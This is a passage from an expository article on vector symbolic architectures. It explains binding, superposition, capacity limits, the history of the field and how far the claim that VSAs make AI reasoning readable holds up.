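# Vector symbolic architectures as a basis for inspectable reasoning

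## What vector symbolic architectures are and why they are called readable

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) is a way of computing with symbols in which each symbol is a long list of numbers called a hypervector, usually a random one with hundreds to thousands of entries. A few fixed operations combine hypervectors into new ones of the same length, so one vector can represent a word, a record, a sequence or a whole scene, and other operations take the parts out again. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing. It began in cognitive science, as a proposal about how networks of neurons might handle grammar and other structured thought, and has since attracted people who want systems they can inspect. The designer of a VSA chooses the vectors and operations in advance, so a person can in principle look inside the system while it runs and recover the symbols it is using. Advocates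 present this as a remedy for the opacity of neural networks.

### Unreadable networks and brittle programs

An artificial neural network passes information from layer to layer as vectors of activity. A network with one unit for each kind of object would be readable. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report on the field, gives the standard objection that the number of units multiplies with each added feature. Telling apart red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares already takes four. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the report that a brain built this way would need "a purple Volkswagen detector".

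The alternative, which trained networks mostly use, is to spread each piece of information over many units. This is economical but harder to read. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) explains that nobody can interpret one entry of such a distributed vector without knowing the others, and that a single entry usually has no defined meaning.

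A conventional symbolic program has named variables and records with named fields, so anyone who knows the layout can look up the age in Pat Smith's record. But such programs are unstable, according to Kanerva's short 1997 tutorial *Fully Distributed Representation*. One incorrect bit or misplaced symbol can wreck a program that otherwise works. That also makes programs hard to learn automatically, because learning methods that proceed by small improvements work poorly when small changes have drastic effects, and good programs are too rare to find by chance.

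### One record in one vector

A VSA is designed to combine the named roles of a symbolic program with the robustness of a distributed vector. Suppose a system must record that a picture shows a red circle. The record has two slots, called roles (shape and colour), and two values, called fillers (circle and red). The designer draws six random hypervectors, one each for shape, colour, circle, square, red and blue. Each hypervector has 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The labelled list of these vectors is called the codebook, or "item memory" in many papers.

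To store the record, the system multiplies each role by its filler, entry by entry, and adds the two products:

record = shape × circle + colour × red

The multiplication is one form of binding, the operation that ties a filler to its role. The addition is called superposition. The result is again a list of 10,000 numbers. Both facts are spread across all the entries, so no section of the list is a separate colour field.

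To find the colour, the system multiplies the record by the colour vector:

colour × record = red + (colour × shape × circle)

The colour vector cancels itself in the second product, since +1 times +1 and −1 times −1 both give 1. That leaves red plus a term that resembles nothing in the codebook and acts as noise, known as crosstalk.

The last step, clean-up, compares the noisy result with every vector in the codebook and returns the most similar one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In this example red scores about 0.71 and the other five vectors typically score about 0.01 or −0.01, so clean-up returns red. Multiplying the record by shape instead would have returned circle.

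Vectors in these architectures can withstand damage that would ruin a conventional record. In the tutorial *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) calculates that if more than a third of the bits in a 10,000-bit vector change, the vector will almost certainly still be closer to its original form than to any unrelated vector in use.

### Why random vectors hardly resemble each other

The scheme depends on the other five scores being close to zero, which they are because the vectors are random and long. If we multiply two random vectors of D entries, each +1 or −1, position by position, each product is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The D products therefore largely cancel, and their sum is typically about √D in size. The cosine is this sum divided by D, so it averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√D.

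| Entries in each vector | Typical size of the cosine | Pairs with a cosine beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about one in three |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | fewer than two in a thousand |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | fewer than one in 10²² |

Kanerva's tutorial reaches the same result by counting differing bits. Two random 10,000-bit strings differ in 5,000 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Fewer than one string in a billion differs from a given string in less than 47% of its bits (a cosine above 0.06).

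A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for exactly 10,000 vectors that are all at right angles to one another. The number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, as Kleyko and colleagues note in their survey. By the figures in the table, a hundred billion random vectors of 10,000 entries would probably not include a single pair with a cosine beyond 0.1. A designer who needs a new symbol can therefore draw another random vector without checking it against the old ones or making the vectors longer.

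Running out of distinct symbols is therefore not a practical problem, but the limit on how many symbols one vector can hold at once is much tighter. Some applications also need vectors that are related to each other. For quantities, designers construct vectors whose similarity follows the similarity of the values they represent, so that the vector for 7 resembles the vector for 8 more than the vector for 70.

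### From tensor products to a named field

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not represent structured thought as symbol systems do. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a reply. Paul Smolensky wanted to escape "the brittleness of symbolic AI systems" while keeping the source of their power. His method binds a role vector to a filler vector by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (the outer product), then adds the outer products for all the pairs to represent the whole structure. The parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure does not overload the network.

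Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries with the outer product produces a million numbers, and binding in a third produces a billion. Tony Plate (1991), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoided this growth by summing the outer product along its diagonals, an operation known as circular convolution. The result is a vector of the same length as the originals, so a bound pair can itself go into a larger structure.

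The compression loses information. Plate (1995) writes in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, the longer journal version, that the combined vector holds its parts "with very poor fidelity", enough to recognise them but not to reconstruct them. The method therefore needs a clean-up step. Reading a hypervector means recognising items from a known list, and this condition matters for every later claim about transparency.

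In the mid-1990s, Kanerva developed the binary spatter code, a version in which vectors are strings of 0s and 1s. Other groups proposed variants with sparse or complex-valued vectors. Ross Gayler's 2003 paper, *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, gave the family its name. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had described four problems that language poses for theories of the brain. One was how the "little star" and the "big star" in one sentence can both be stars and yet stay distinct. Gayler argued that these little-known models could solve all four problems without training. Kanerva's 2009 tutorial introduced the family's other name, hyperdimensional computing.

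The field long remained small. Interest has grown with work on low-power, error-prone computer hardware, where a representation that tolerates errors has an advantage. The founders' programme also continues. In *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, Kanerva (2025) models human and animal learning with 10,000-dimensional vectors and a large memory to store them.

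*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which presents a version of the programming language Lisp in vector-symbolic form, defines a VSA by three requirements. It needs a product that turns two vectors into a third of the same kind, an approximate inverse that recovers something correlated with one vector when the other is known, and a rule for choosing which vectors count as symbols. Nobody has specified such a rule for an ordinary trained network.

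### The systems on the other side of the comparison

Current language models use a network design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token, and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant the other tokens are to a given token and mixes information from them into its vector accordingly. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Training shapes the hidden states but does not provide a codebook for interpreting them.

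Researchers have still built tools to read hidden states. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns during training. People then label a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active. These labels are interpretations added after the computation, whereas a VSA's labels are assigned before it.

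The two traditions have started to overlap. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) uses a VSA codebook of human-readable concepts to decode the hidden states of language models. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as a soft, approximate form of VSA algebra.

### The transparency claim

The 2023 Quanta Magazine article makes the strongest claim for readability. It reported that, to Olshausen and many others, the field promises a world in which "machine-made decisions are entirely transparent". The article later states this as a present fact: "The algebra clearly tells you why the system chose the answer it did." It adds that traditional neural networks offer nothing of the kind. Olshausen said that people should be able to understand an AI system "just like we understand an airplane or a television set".

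The claim is narrower in the technical literature. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) compares how a VSA builds structures from known parts with how conventional software does, and contrasts it with modern neural networks, whose activity vectors "often can not be readily parsed". Kanerva's 2009 tutorial describes a record like the red circle above as self-contained, "with nothing left implicit", because the vector contains both the roles and their fillers.

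If a designer builds a vector from a known codebook by known operations, and does not put too much into it, probability theory guarantees that a reader can recover the right labels almost every time. But the reader needs the codebook and must know which operations built the vector. Kleyko and colleagues note that a compound hypervector is not immediately decodable, and that a reader has to take it apart step by step and compare the pieces with stored vectors. The 10,000 numbers alone are no easier to read than a hidden state, because the individual entries have no meaning in either case. Kanerva's phrase "nothing left implicit" is therefore accurate about the record but leaves out what a reader needs to decode it.

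The first thing that needs testing is how the vectors are produced. In the hybrid systems that Olshausen, the IBM researcher Abbas Rahimi and others are developing, a trained neural network turns sensory input into hypervectors, which the algebra then manipulates. The algebra can explain how the system got from "red circle" to its answer, but not why the network produced "red circle". If the network has learned to respond to the lighting instead of the color, the vector will still decode to "red", and the explanation based on that label will be wrong even though it looks clear.

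An engineer who understands an airplane knows what each part does and what happens when it fails, not just what each part is called. Olshausen's comparison fits a system only if it meets four conditions: a reader can decode its symbols, the symbols leave out nothing that matters, the system acts on them, and the labels describe the symbols correctly. The guarantee from probability theory covers only the first condition.

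Calling vector symbolic architectures readable is partly a claim that they are easier to read than neural networks. That comparison depends on how much people can read in a transformer, so it should be judged against results from probes and sparse autoencoders. If attention approximates binding and unbinding, the two kinds of system may also differ less than the comparison implies.

Even the people quoted in the 2023 article saw scale as an open problem. Cornelia Fermüller, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said the approach still had to handle real-world problems at sizes closer to those of modern neural networks. Rahimi asked how to search efficiently over a billion items. This matters for readability because symbols can be read only after clean-up, which is a search through the codebook.

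## Binding: recording which value fills which role

The record of the red circle worked because the system multiplied each role by its filler before adding the results. Addition alone would have failed. If every word has one random vector, then

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog

because the order of a sum makes no difference. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector, and no reader can tell them apart afterwards. Kleyko and colleagues call this loss the "superposition catastrophe" and count it among the reasons people once doubted that neural networks could represent structure at all. If a network represents "a with b" and "b with c" at the same time, then a, b and c are all active, and the same activity could have come from "a with c" and b alone.

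Binding each word to a role separates the two sentences:

- agent × dog + verb × bites + patient × man
- agent × man + verb × bites + patient × dog

These vectors share one term out of three, so their cosine is about 0.33 instead of 1. Multiplying the first vector by agent and cleaning up the result returns dog, and doing the same to the second returns man.

### What a binding operation must do

*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) lists three requirements for binding, taken from Plate. First, the bound vector must resemble neither of its inputs. Second, similar inputs must give similar results, so that binding a slightly damaged role to a slightly damaged filler still gives a vector close to the original bound pair. If each input has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its original, the new bound pair has a similarity of about 0.81 to the original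 pair. Third, binding must have an inverse, called unbinding.

Binding should also distribute over addition, so that a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. One unbinding step then acts on every pair in a record.

### Six formulas

Smolensky's outer product turns a filler f and a role r into a table with entries fᵢrⱼ. The sum of these tables is called a tensor product representation (TPR). Suppose the role shape is (1, 1), the role colour is (1, −1), the filler circle is (2, 3) and the filler red is (5, 1). Binding circle to shape and red to colour gives two tables, whose sum has the rows (7, −3) and (4, 2). Multiplying each row by (1, 1) entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by 2 recovers the shape, (2, 3), which is exactly circle. The same steps with (1, −1) return (5, 1), which is red.

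The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. With two-entry role vectors, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third role would mix with the first two. Researchers have since fitted TPRs to the hidden states of language models, but as a working data format, TPRs still have the problem of growing size described earlier.

The other methods compress the outer product back into a vector of the original length. The formula for Plate's circular convolution is

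cⱼ = Σₖ aₖ b₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎

Positions count in a circle, so the one before the first is the last. For vectors of three entries, the nine products collapse into three sums:

- c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁
- c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂
- c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

Unbinding uses circular correlation, bⱼ ≈ Σₖ aₖ c₍ₖ₊ⱼ₎, which recovers the original vector only approximately. With random, normally distributed entries, the recovered vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original even with just one pair. The cosine falls to about 0.5 after two successive bindings and unbindings and to about 0.35 after three, so a system that nests structures this way has to clean up the recovered vector between steps. An exact inverse exists, but Schlegel and colleagues note that the approximate one is less sensitive to noise.

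Multiplying +1/−1 vectors entry by entry, cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, keeps only the main diagonal of the table. Each vector is its own inverse, so the same operation binds and unbinds. Kanerva's binary version replaces multiplication with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, the two methods are identical.

Complex-valued vectors represent each entry by an angle, or phase. Binding adds the angles, θc = θa + θb, and unbinding subtracts them, with both wrapping around at 360°. The similarity of two vectors is the average cosine of the differences between their angles. This method is circular convolution in the frequency domain, with every entry's magnitude fixed at one. If only 0° and 180° are allowed, it becomes the +1/−1 method.

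Sparse block codes divide a vector into blocks and put a single 1 in each block, with 0s elsewhere. Binding two vectors adds the positions of their 1s in each block. In blocks of 20, positions 7 and 16 add to 23, which wraps round to 3. Unbinding subtracts 7 from 3 to get −4, which wraps round to the original 16.

| Method | Numbers in the bound pair | Unbinding a single pair | Does swapping the inputs change the result? |
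|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | D² | exact | yes |
| Circular convolution | D | approximate | no |
| Multiplication of +1/−1 vectors | D | exact | no |
| XOR of binary vectors | D | exact | no |
| Phase addition | D | exact | no |
| Sparse block codes | D | exact | no |

Unbinding is exact only for a single pair. When a record contains several pairs, the others add crosstalk to the recovered value in every fixed-length method. Schlegel and colleagues also cover two methods that bind by matrix multiplication. Order does matter in these methods, but they need about D² steps, compared with D for elementwise multiplication.

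### The dollar of Mexico

Binding can do more than store facts. Kanerva's 2009 tutorial uses it to answer the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" Taken literally, the question makes no sense, because Mexico's record does not contain a dollar. The answer depends on the dollar's role in another country. In a version with three roles and +1/−1 vectors, the records are:

- US record = name × USA + capital × Washington + currency × dollar
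- Mexican record = name × Mexico + capital × Mexico City + currency × peso

Multiplying the two records gives nine terms, one for each combination of a US pair with a Mexican pair. The roles cancel in terms where they match. The right-hand column shows each term multiplied by dollar.

| Term in US record × Mexican record | After multiplying by dollar |
|---|---|
| USA × Mexico | dollar × USA × Mexico |
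| name × USA × capital × Mexico City | dollar × name × USA × capital × Mexico City |
| name × USA × currency × peso | dollar × name × USA × currency × peso |
| capital × Washington × name × Mexico | dollar × capital × Washington × name × Mexico |
| Washington × Mexico City | dollar × Washington × Mexico City |
| capital × Washington × currency × peso | dollar × capital × Washington × currency × peso |
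| currency × dollar × name × Mexico | currency × name × Mexico |
| currency × dollar × capital × Mexico City | currency × capital × Mexico City |
| dollar × peso | **peso** |

Of the nine terms in the sum, only peso is in the codebook. The other eight are products of three or more unrelated vectors, so they resemble no known symbol. The terms are about equally strong and nearly at right angles to each other, so the sum has a cosine of about 1/√9, or 0.33, with peso. Its cosine with every other symbol is close to zero, so clean-up returns peso.

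The product of the two records also works for other questions, so multiplying it by Washington returns Mexico City. The system doesn't need to identify "currency" as the relevant role, but a reader can multiply the US record by dollar to find that role and see why the system answered "peso".

Programmers have implemented the example with several of these types of vector. *Replicating "What’s the Dollar of Mexico?" in HyperdimensionalComputing.jl* uses vectors of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and *Sparse binding demo* uses sparse block codes of 2,000 entries divided into 100 blocks.

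Schlegel and colleagues point out that the derivation above depends on vectors that are their own inverses. For other methods, they recommend first unbinding dollar from the US record to get its role, then unbinding that role from the Mexican record. They consider it a disadvantage that both records must be stored. Phase vectors avoid this need. Binding the Mexican record to the inverse of the US record produces a single vector that turns dollar into peso, and the inverse of that vector turns peso into dollar.

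### Order and nesting

Most of these methods ignore the order of their inputs, so binding alone cannot tell "the" from "het". The usual remedy is permutation, a fixed reshuffling of a vector's entries, such as moving each entry one place along. A shuffled random vector no longer resembles the original, but reversing the shuffle restores it exactly. Writing P for the shuffle, a system can encode "the" as

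P(P(t)) × P(h) × e

and "het" then gets a different vector. Kanerva's 2025 paper describes a language identifier that works this way. It adds up the vectors of all the three-letter sequences in a text to make a profile of 10,000 numbers, then compares the profile of a test sentence with those of 21 European Union languages. With about a million bytes of text per language, it identified 97.3% of 21,000 test sentences correctly, and most of its mistakes were within the same language family. The whole experiment took less than eight minutes on a laptop.

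Permutation also fixes a problem with structures inside structures. In "Bill knows that John kissed Mary", a whole clause fills the object role of "knows". A simple encoding is

agent × Bill + verb × knows + object × (agent × John + verb × kissed + object × Mary)

Multiplying out the brackets produces object × object × Mary. With +1/−1 vectors the two objects cancel, leaving Mary in the sentence without any role. Shuffling the inner clause before binding it prevents this, because the product becomes object × P(object) × P(Mary), where P is the shuffle and nothing cancels. To find out who was kissed, a reader must know the shuffle, because they have to multiply by object, reverse the shuffle and multiply by object again.

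*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* mentions a related use, applying a different permutation to each input before multiplying. The product then depends on which input is on the left and which is on the right, which is enough to build the branches of a tree.

### Numbers as powers of a vector

Fractional power encoding is one way to give nearby numbers similar vectors. It represents each number x by binding the same base vector to itself x times. With phase vectors, this means multiplying every angle by x, so x need not be a whole number. The table shows a base vector with four entries.

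| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vector | 40° | −100° | 75° | 160° |
| Code for 2.5 | 100° | 110° | −172.5° | 40° |
| Code for 1.5 | 60° | −150° | 112.5° | −120° |
| The two codes bound together | 160° | −40° | −60° | −80° |
| Code for 4 | 160° | −40° | −60° | −80° |

The last two rows match because binding adds the angles, and 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Binding therefore adds the numbers without decoding them first. Two base vectors, one for each direction, can encode a position on a plane in the same way, and binding that code to the code for a displacement gives the code for the new position.

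If the base angles are spread evenly around the circle, two numbers a distance d apart have an expected similarity of sin(πd)/(πd), which is 0.90 at a distance of 0.25, 0.64 at 0.5 and zero at 1. The designer sets the scale. Dividing every number by ten before encoding raises the similarity of 7 and 8 from zero to 0.98 and gives 7 and 70 a similarity of 0.04. A reader therefore needs to know both the scale and the base vector.

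### Jackendoff's challenges

Gayler's answers to Jackendoff use the +1/−1 method. Jackendoff's first challenge was the amount of binding in language. His analysis of "The little star's beside a big star" covers sound, grammar, meaning and spatial layout, and Gayler counts roughly 130 elements and 160 relations in it. A listener assembles all this in the time it takes to hear the sentence, usually without having heard it before. Gayler answers that binding takes a single pass and works as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. But the formulas do not decide which elements to bind, and Gayler acknowledges that no existing system could build whatever structure its input required. Vector capacity is also a concern, and Kanerva's 2025 paper suggests putting fewer than ten items in a vector at a time and splitting larger structures into chunks.

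The second challenge was how to represent two instances of the same thing. Adding star to star gives only 2 × star, a longer version of the same vector. Binding helps with a little star and a big star, since little × star and big × star are dissimilar. It fails with a little star and a red star, because

little × star + red × star = (little + red) × star

which also describes one star that is both little and red. Gayler therefore gives each object a frame, a vector that multiplies all of that object's properties and keeps them apart from those of other objects. Instead of drawing a new random vector for every frame, he computes it by shuffling the object's own description, so the object becomes P(description) × description.

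This makes the object harder to read, because a reader needs part of the description to recover the rest. If the description is kind × star + size × little, multiplying the object by P(kind × star) returns both properties plus noise. In a scene with two stars, the same query returns a mixture of both stars' properties. Two objects with identical descriptions get identical vectors, which Gayler considers reasonable, so telling them apart requires other information, such as their positions.

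Variables were the third challenge. A rule of grammar has placeholders that can take any value. Here a variable is simply another vector, and multiplying it by a value assigns the value. Multiplication can also substitute one symbol for another throughout a structure:

(x × b) × (x × y + x × z) = b × y + b × z

This works when every term contains x. But Kanerva's tutorial shows that when two records agree in two fields and differ in the third, the substitution that corrects the third field also multiplies the other two and turns them into noise. This is a disadvantage compared with an ordinary record, where a program can edit one field without changing the others.

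The last challenge concerned memory. In a typical neural network, the current thought is a vector of activity and long-term knowledge is a matrix of connection strengths, so a structure must change form to move between them. Gayler replies that a VSA uses vectors of the same length for both and can store a new association in one step, by addition. Kanerva's 2025 design follows this plan, with a working memory that assembles vectors and a long-term memory that stores them. The long-term memory is still physically a large table, with each vector spread over many locations, so only the vectors going in and out have the same form as those in working memory.

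Gayler's answers show that the algebra can express the structures Jackendoff described, but they are not a working model of language. Gayler says good performance will have to come from good design, because training cannot make up for a poor one.

### The independence of role and filler

The psychologist John Hummel and his colleagues object to binding by multiplication itself. In the notation *loves(John, Mary)* and *loves(Mary, John)*, the symbol for John is the same in both places, so anything a system knows about John applies whichever role he has. Multiplication produces a new vector for each combination. For the outer product, the similarity of two bound pairs is

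cos(pair 1, pair 2) = cos(role 1, role 2) × cos(filler 1, filler 2)

and the fixed-length methods follow the same rule approximately. If the fillers are unrelated, the second factor is close to zero, and sharing a role makes no difference. A network that has learned something about John as a lover has no reason to apply it to Susan as a lover.

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, tested tensor-product binding against human judgement with phrases such as "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin". People judged fuzzy cacti and fuzzy penguins similar, even though they judged cacti and penguins dissimilar, but the tensor products of the two phrases have a similarity near zero. Martin and Doumas conclude that a brain that bound by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought.

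Hummel and his colleagues propose binding by timing instead. The units for a role and its filler fire together, or one just after the other, so John has the same pattern of activity in every role. But firing patterns do not last, and the researchers accept that long-term memory also needs some form of combined code.

The filler can still be recovered after binding, because multiplying fuzzy × cactus by fuzzy gives back exactly the cactus vector. A system that unbinds before it compares can therefore use everything it has stored about cacti. Adding fuzzy itself to each pair also makes fuzzy things similar without unbinding, and raises the similarity of the two phrases to about 0.5.

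The claim about generalisation has a more direct counterexample. Kanerva, in *Large Patterns Make Great Symbols*, combined several examples of "x is the mother of y, so x is the parent of y" into one vector, then used it to draw the conclusion for new people. The algebra shows why this is possible. Write "Anna is the mother of Bill" as mother₁ × Anna + mother₂ × Bill, and "Anna is the parent of Bill" as parent₁ × Anna + parent₂ × Bill. Multiplying the two statements gives

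mother₁ × parent₁ + mother₂ × parent₂ + noise

Anna and Bill have cancelled out of the meaningful terms, leaving a rule that refers only to roles. Applied to "Carol is the mother of Dan", the rule produces parent₁ × Carol + parent₂ × Dan plus noise. With +1/−1 vectors, the cosine between this result and the correct conclusion is about 0.5 after one example and rises towards 0.71 with more.

According to Kanerva's tutorial, the method fails when the same relation appears in both the premises and the conclusion, as in "if x is a brother of y and y is a brother of z, then x is a brother of z". The result then resembles the premise "y is a brother of z" more than the conclusion. So Hummel's objection holds for systems that compare bound vectors directly, and Martin and Doumas have evidence that people's similarity judgements do not work that way. The objection does not show that multiplication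 prevents a system from applying a rule to new fillers, since Kanerva's example does that.

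## Superposition, noise and capacity: how many symbols one vector can hold

Clean-up found peso easily in the Mexican example because only eight other terms interfered with it. Every further item in a vector adds crosstalk, and at some point clean-up starts to return the wrong symbol. A vector's capacity is the number of items it can hold before these errors become too frequent. It depends on the length of the vector, the size of the codebook and the acceptable error rate.

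### Signal and noise

Suppose a record contains k role–filler pairs built from random +1/−1 vectors of length D. Multiplying it by one role leaves that role's filler plus k − 1 products that behave like random vectors. Clean-up then scores each codebook vector by its dot product with this sum.

The right filler contributes exactly D to its own score, because each entry times itself is 1. Each of the other k − 1 vectors contributes the sum of D random +1s and −1s, which has mean 0 and variance D. The right filler therefore scores D on average, with variance (k − 1)D. A symbol that is absent from the sum gets only random contributions, so it scores 0 on average, with variance kD.

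Clean-up fails when an absent symbol outscores the right one. The difference between their scores has mean D and variance (k − 1)D + kD = (2k − 1)D. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the separation:

D / √((2k − 1)D) = √(D / (2k − 1))

With 50 items in a vector of 1,000 entries, the separation is 3.2 standard deviations. Each wrong symbol then has about a 0.07% chance of outscoring the right one, so in a codebook with 1,000 wrong symbols, about 0.7 of them should do so on average. With 10,000 entries, the separation is 10 standard deviations, and practically no wrong symbols outscore the right one.

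| Entries in the vector (50 items stored) | Separation | Wrong symbols expected to outscore the right one, out of 1,000 | Chance of a wrong readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 12 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 10⁻²⁰ | practically zero |

The chance of error at 1,000 entries is 12%, not 70%, because the errors cluster. In most readouts no wrong symbol outscores the right one, but when crosstalk happens to lower the right symbol's score, several wrong symbols outscore it at once.

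### Half a bit per entry

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) extended this kind of calculation to many vector symbolic architectures. They found that, for large k, accuracy depends only on the codebook size and the ratio D/k. The type of entry (+1/−1, normally distributed or complex) and the method of marking positions (permutation, circular convolution or a random matrix) make no difference. Their simulations matched the formula. In a 1,000-unit network, trained encoding and decoding vectors did no better than random ones.

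When errors are rare, their theory gives a simple rule for the length required, where m is the number of symbols in the codebook and ε is the error rate:

D ≈ 4k × [ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)]

For 50 items, 1,000 symbols and a 1% error rate, the rule gives about 2,200 entries. Storing 100 items takes twice as many. With 50 items and a million symbols, the requirement rises only to about 3,500. The rule somewhat overestimates the entries needed, since the exact calculation in the table gives an error rate well below 1% at 2,000 entries.

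Frady and colleagues also measured capacity in bits of information. A vector can return up to about 0.5 bits per entry ("per neuron" in their paper) with a large codebook, and nearly 0.4 with an alphabet of 27 characters. Plate's older approximation gave 0.11 to 0.15.

A vector must hold less than these maximums to be read reliably. By the same formulas, a vector of 10,000 entries returns the most information when it holds about 1,500 letters, but roughly three in ten readouts are then wrong. For 99% accuracy, it can hold at most about 460 letters, or 0.2 bits per entry.

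The half-bit limit also assumes that each item is read in a single step. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) shows that decoding the whole vector can recover more. One of its methods guesses the symbol at every position, subtracts the guesses for all positions but one, and decodes that position again with less crosstalk. If many of the first guesses are wrong, the subtraction adds noise, so another version removes one symbol at a time, starting with the most certain. With vectors of 500 entries, the best combination of methods reached 1.40 bits per entry for small codebooks and 1.26 for larger ones, up from previous records of 1.20 and 0.60, but it required much more computation.

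Another option is to take the vectors from an error-correcting code instead of choosing them at random, as *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) does. The paper's algorithm is guaranteed to recover all the items in a sum as long as any added noise stays within stated bounds.

### Why published capacities differ

Schlegel and colleagues measured capacity directly by adding up k vectors from a codebook of 1,000 and retrieving the k codebook vectors most similar to the sum. They looked for the shortest vector length that gave 99% accuracy, then repeated the test with role–filler pairs. The table gives the results for 15 items.

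| Type of vector | Entries needed for 15 vectors | Entries needed for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| +1/−1, sum kept as whole numbers | 470 | 490 |
| +1/−1, sum clipped to +1/−1 | 790 | 780 |
| Binary, with XOR | 750 | 750 |
| Real-valued, with circular convolution | 510 | 520 |
| Phases | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse block codes | 320 | 410 |

Binding reduces capacity very little, except in the sparse code. Phase vectors appear much more efficient than the others, despite the finding that the type of vector makes no difference, partly because researchers count entries differently. Schlegel and colleagues count a complex number as one entry, but Frady and colleagues count it as two because it has a real and an imaginary part. On the second count, the phase vectors need 660 numbers, not 330.

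Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) report higher limits in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*. They wanted to describe each traffic scene in a single vector, and counted a symbol as present if its cosine with the sum exceeded a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 2/√D, vectors of 256, 512 and 1,024 entries held roughly 50, 100 and 200 items. A stricter threshold of 3/√D halved these numbers. In 256-entry vectors, stored and absent symbols became nearly indistinguishable beyond 80 items.

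The derivation above explains these numbers. A stored item has a typical cosine of 1/√k with the sum, which drops below 2/√D when k exceeds D/4 and below 3/√D when k exceeds D/9. For a vector with 512 entries, these limits are 128 and 57 items, slightly more than the experiment found.

At about 510 entries, the limit is 15 items in one experiment and 50 or 100 in the other, though both use the same kind of vector. The limits differ mostly because the experiments use different standards of success. About 2% of unrelated vectors exceed a cosine of 2/√D, so the looser threshold would add some 23 false members from a codebook of 1,000. Without a codebook size and an error rate, a capacity figure is of little use for judging whether a person could read the vector.

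### Guarantees, and a link to Bloom filters

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves how long vectors must be for several tasks. Testing whether a symbol belongs to a set requires the length to grow in proportion to the number of items in the set and to the logarithm of the codebook size. The bound for counting exactly how many symbols two sums share grows with the product of the two set sizes, so for two sets of 50 symbols it scales with 2,500 instead of 50.

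Clarkson and colleagues also connect these vectors to the Bloom filter, a data structure programmers have used for about fifty years to record which items are in a set. To store an item, the program sets a few randomly chosen bits to 1. To look the item up, it checks whether all those bits are 1. A stored item always passes, but an absent item also passes if other items have set all its bits. A Bloom filter is a superposition of sparse binary vectors, with each entry capped at 1, and its false positives are a form of crosstalk. Compressing a set ordinarily leads to this kind of capacity limit, which computer scientists had studied long before anyone connected the two fields.

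Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, distinguish two guarantees. If someone chooses a set without looking at the codebook, a vector length proportional to the number of items is enough to make a correct readout very likely. A guarantee for every possible set at once needs a length proportional to the square of that number, because it has to cover the worst combinations of symbols.

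The stronger guarantee holds for sets of up to s symbols if every pair of codebook vectors has a cosine below 1/(2s). Among 1,000 random vectors of 10,000 entries, the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about 0.05, so the guarantee covers sets of up to about ten symbols. Kanerva similarly advises putting fewer than ten items in a vector, although a typical set can be far larger and still decode correctly.

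### Clipping, nesting and similar symbols

The calculations so far mostly assume that the system keeps the exact sum. Many systems instead clip each entry to its sign, +1 or −1, so that it takes only one bit. For large sums, clipping reduces the vector's effective length to 2/π, or about 64%, of its actual length, so the vector has to be about 1.6 times as long to compensate. The measured ratio in the table above is similar, at 790 to 470.

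Thomas and colleagues show that milder clipping, which limits the entries of a sum of k vectors to a range on the order of √k, has a negligible effect on accuracy. Entries are typically about √k in size, which is about 7 for a sum of 50 vectors.

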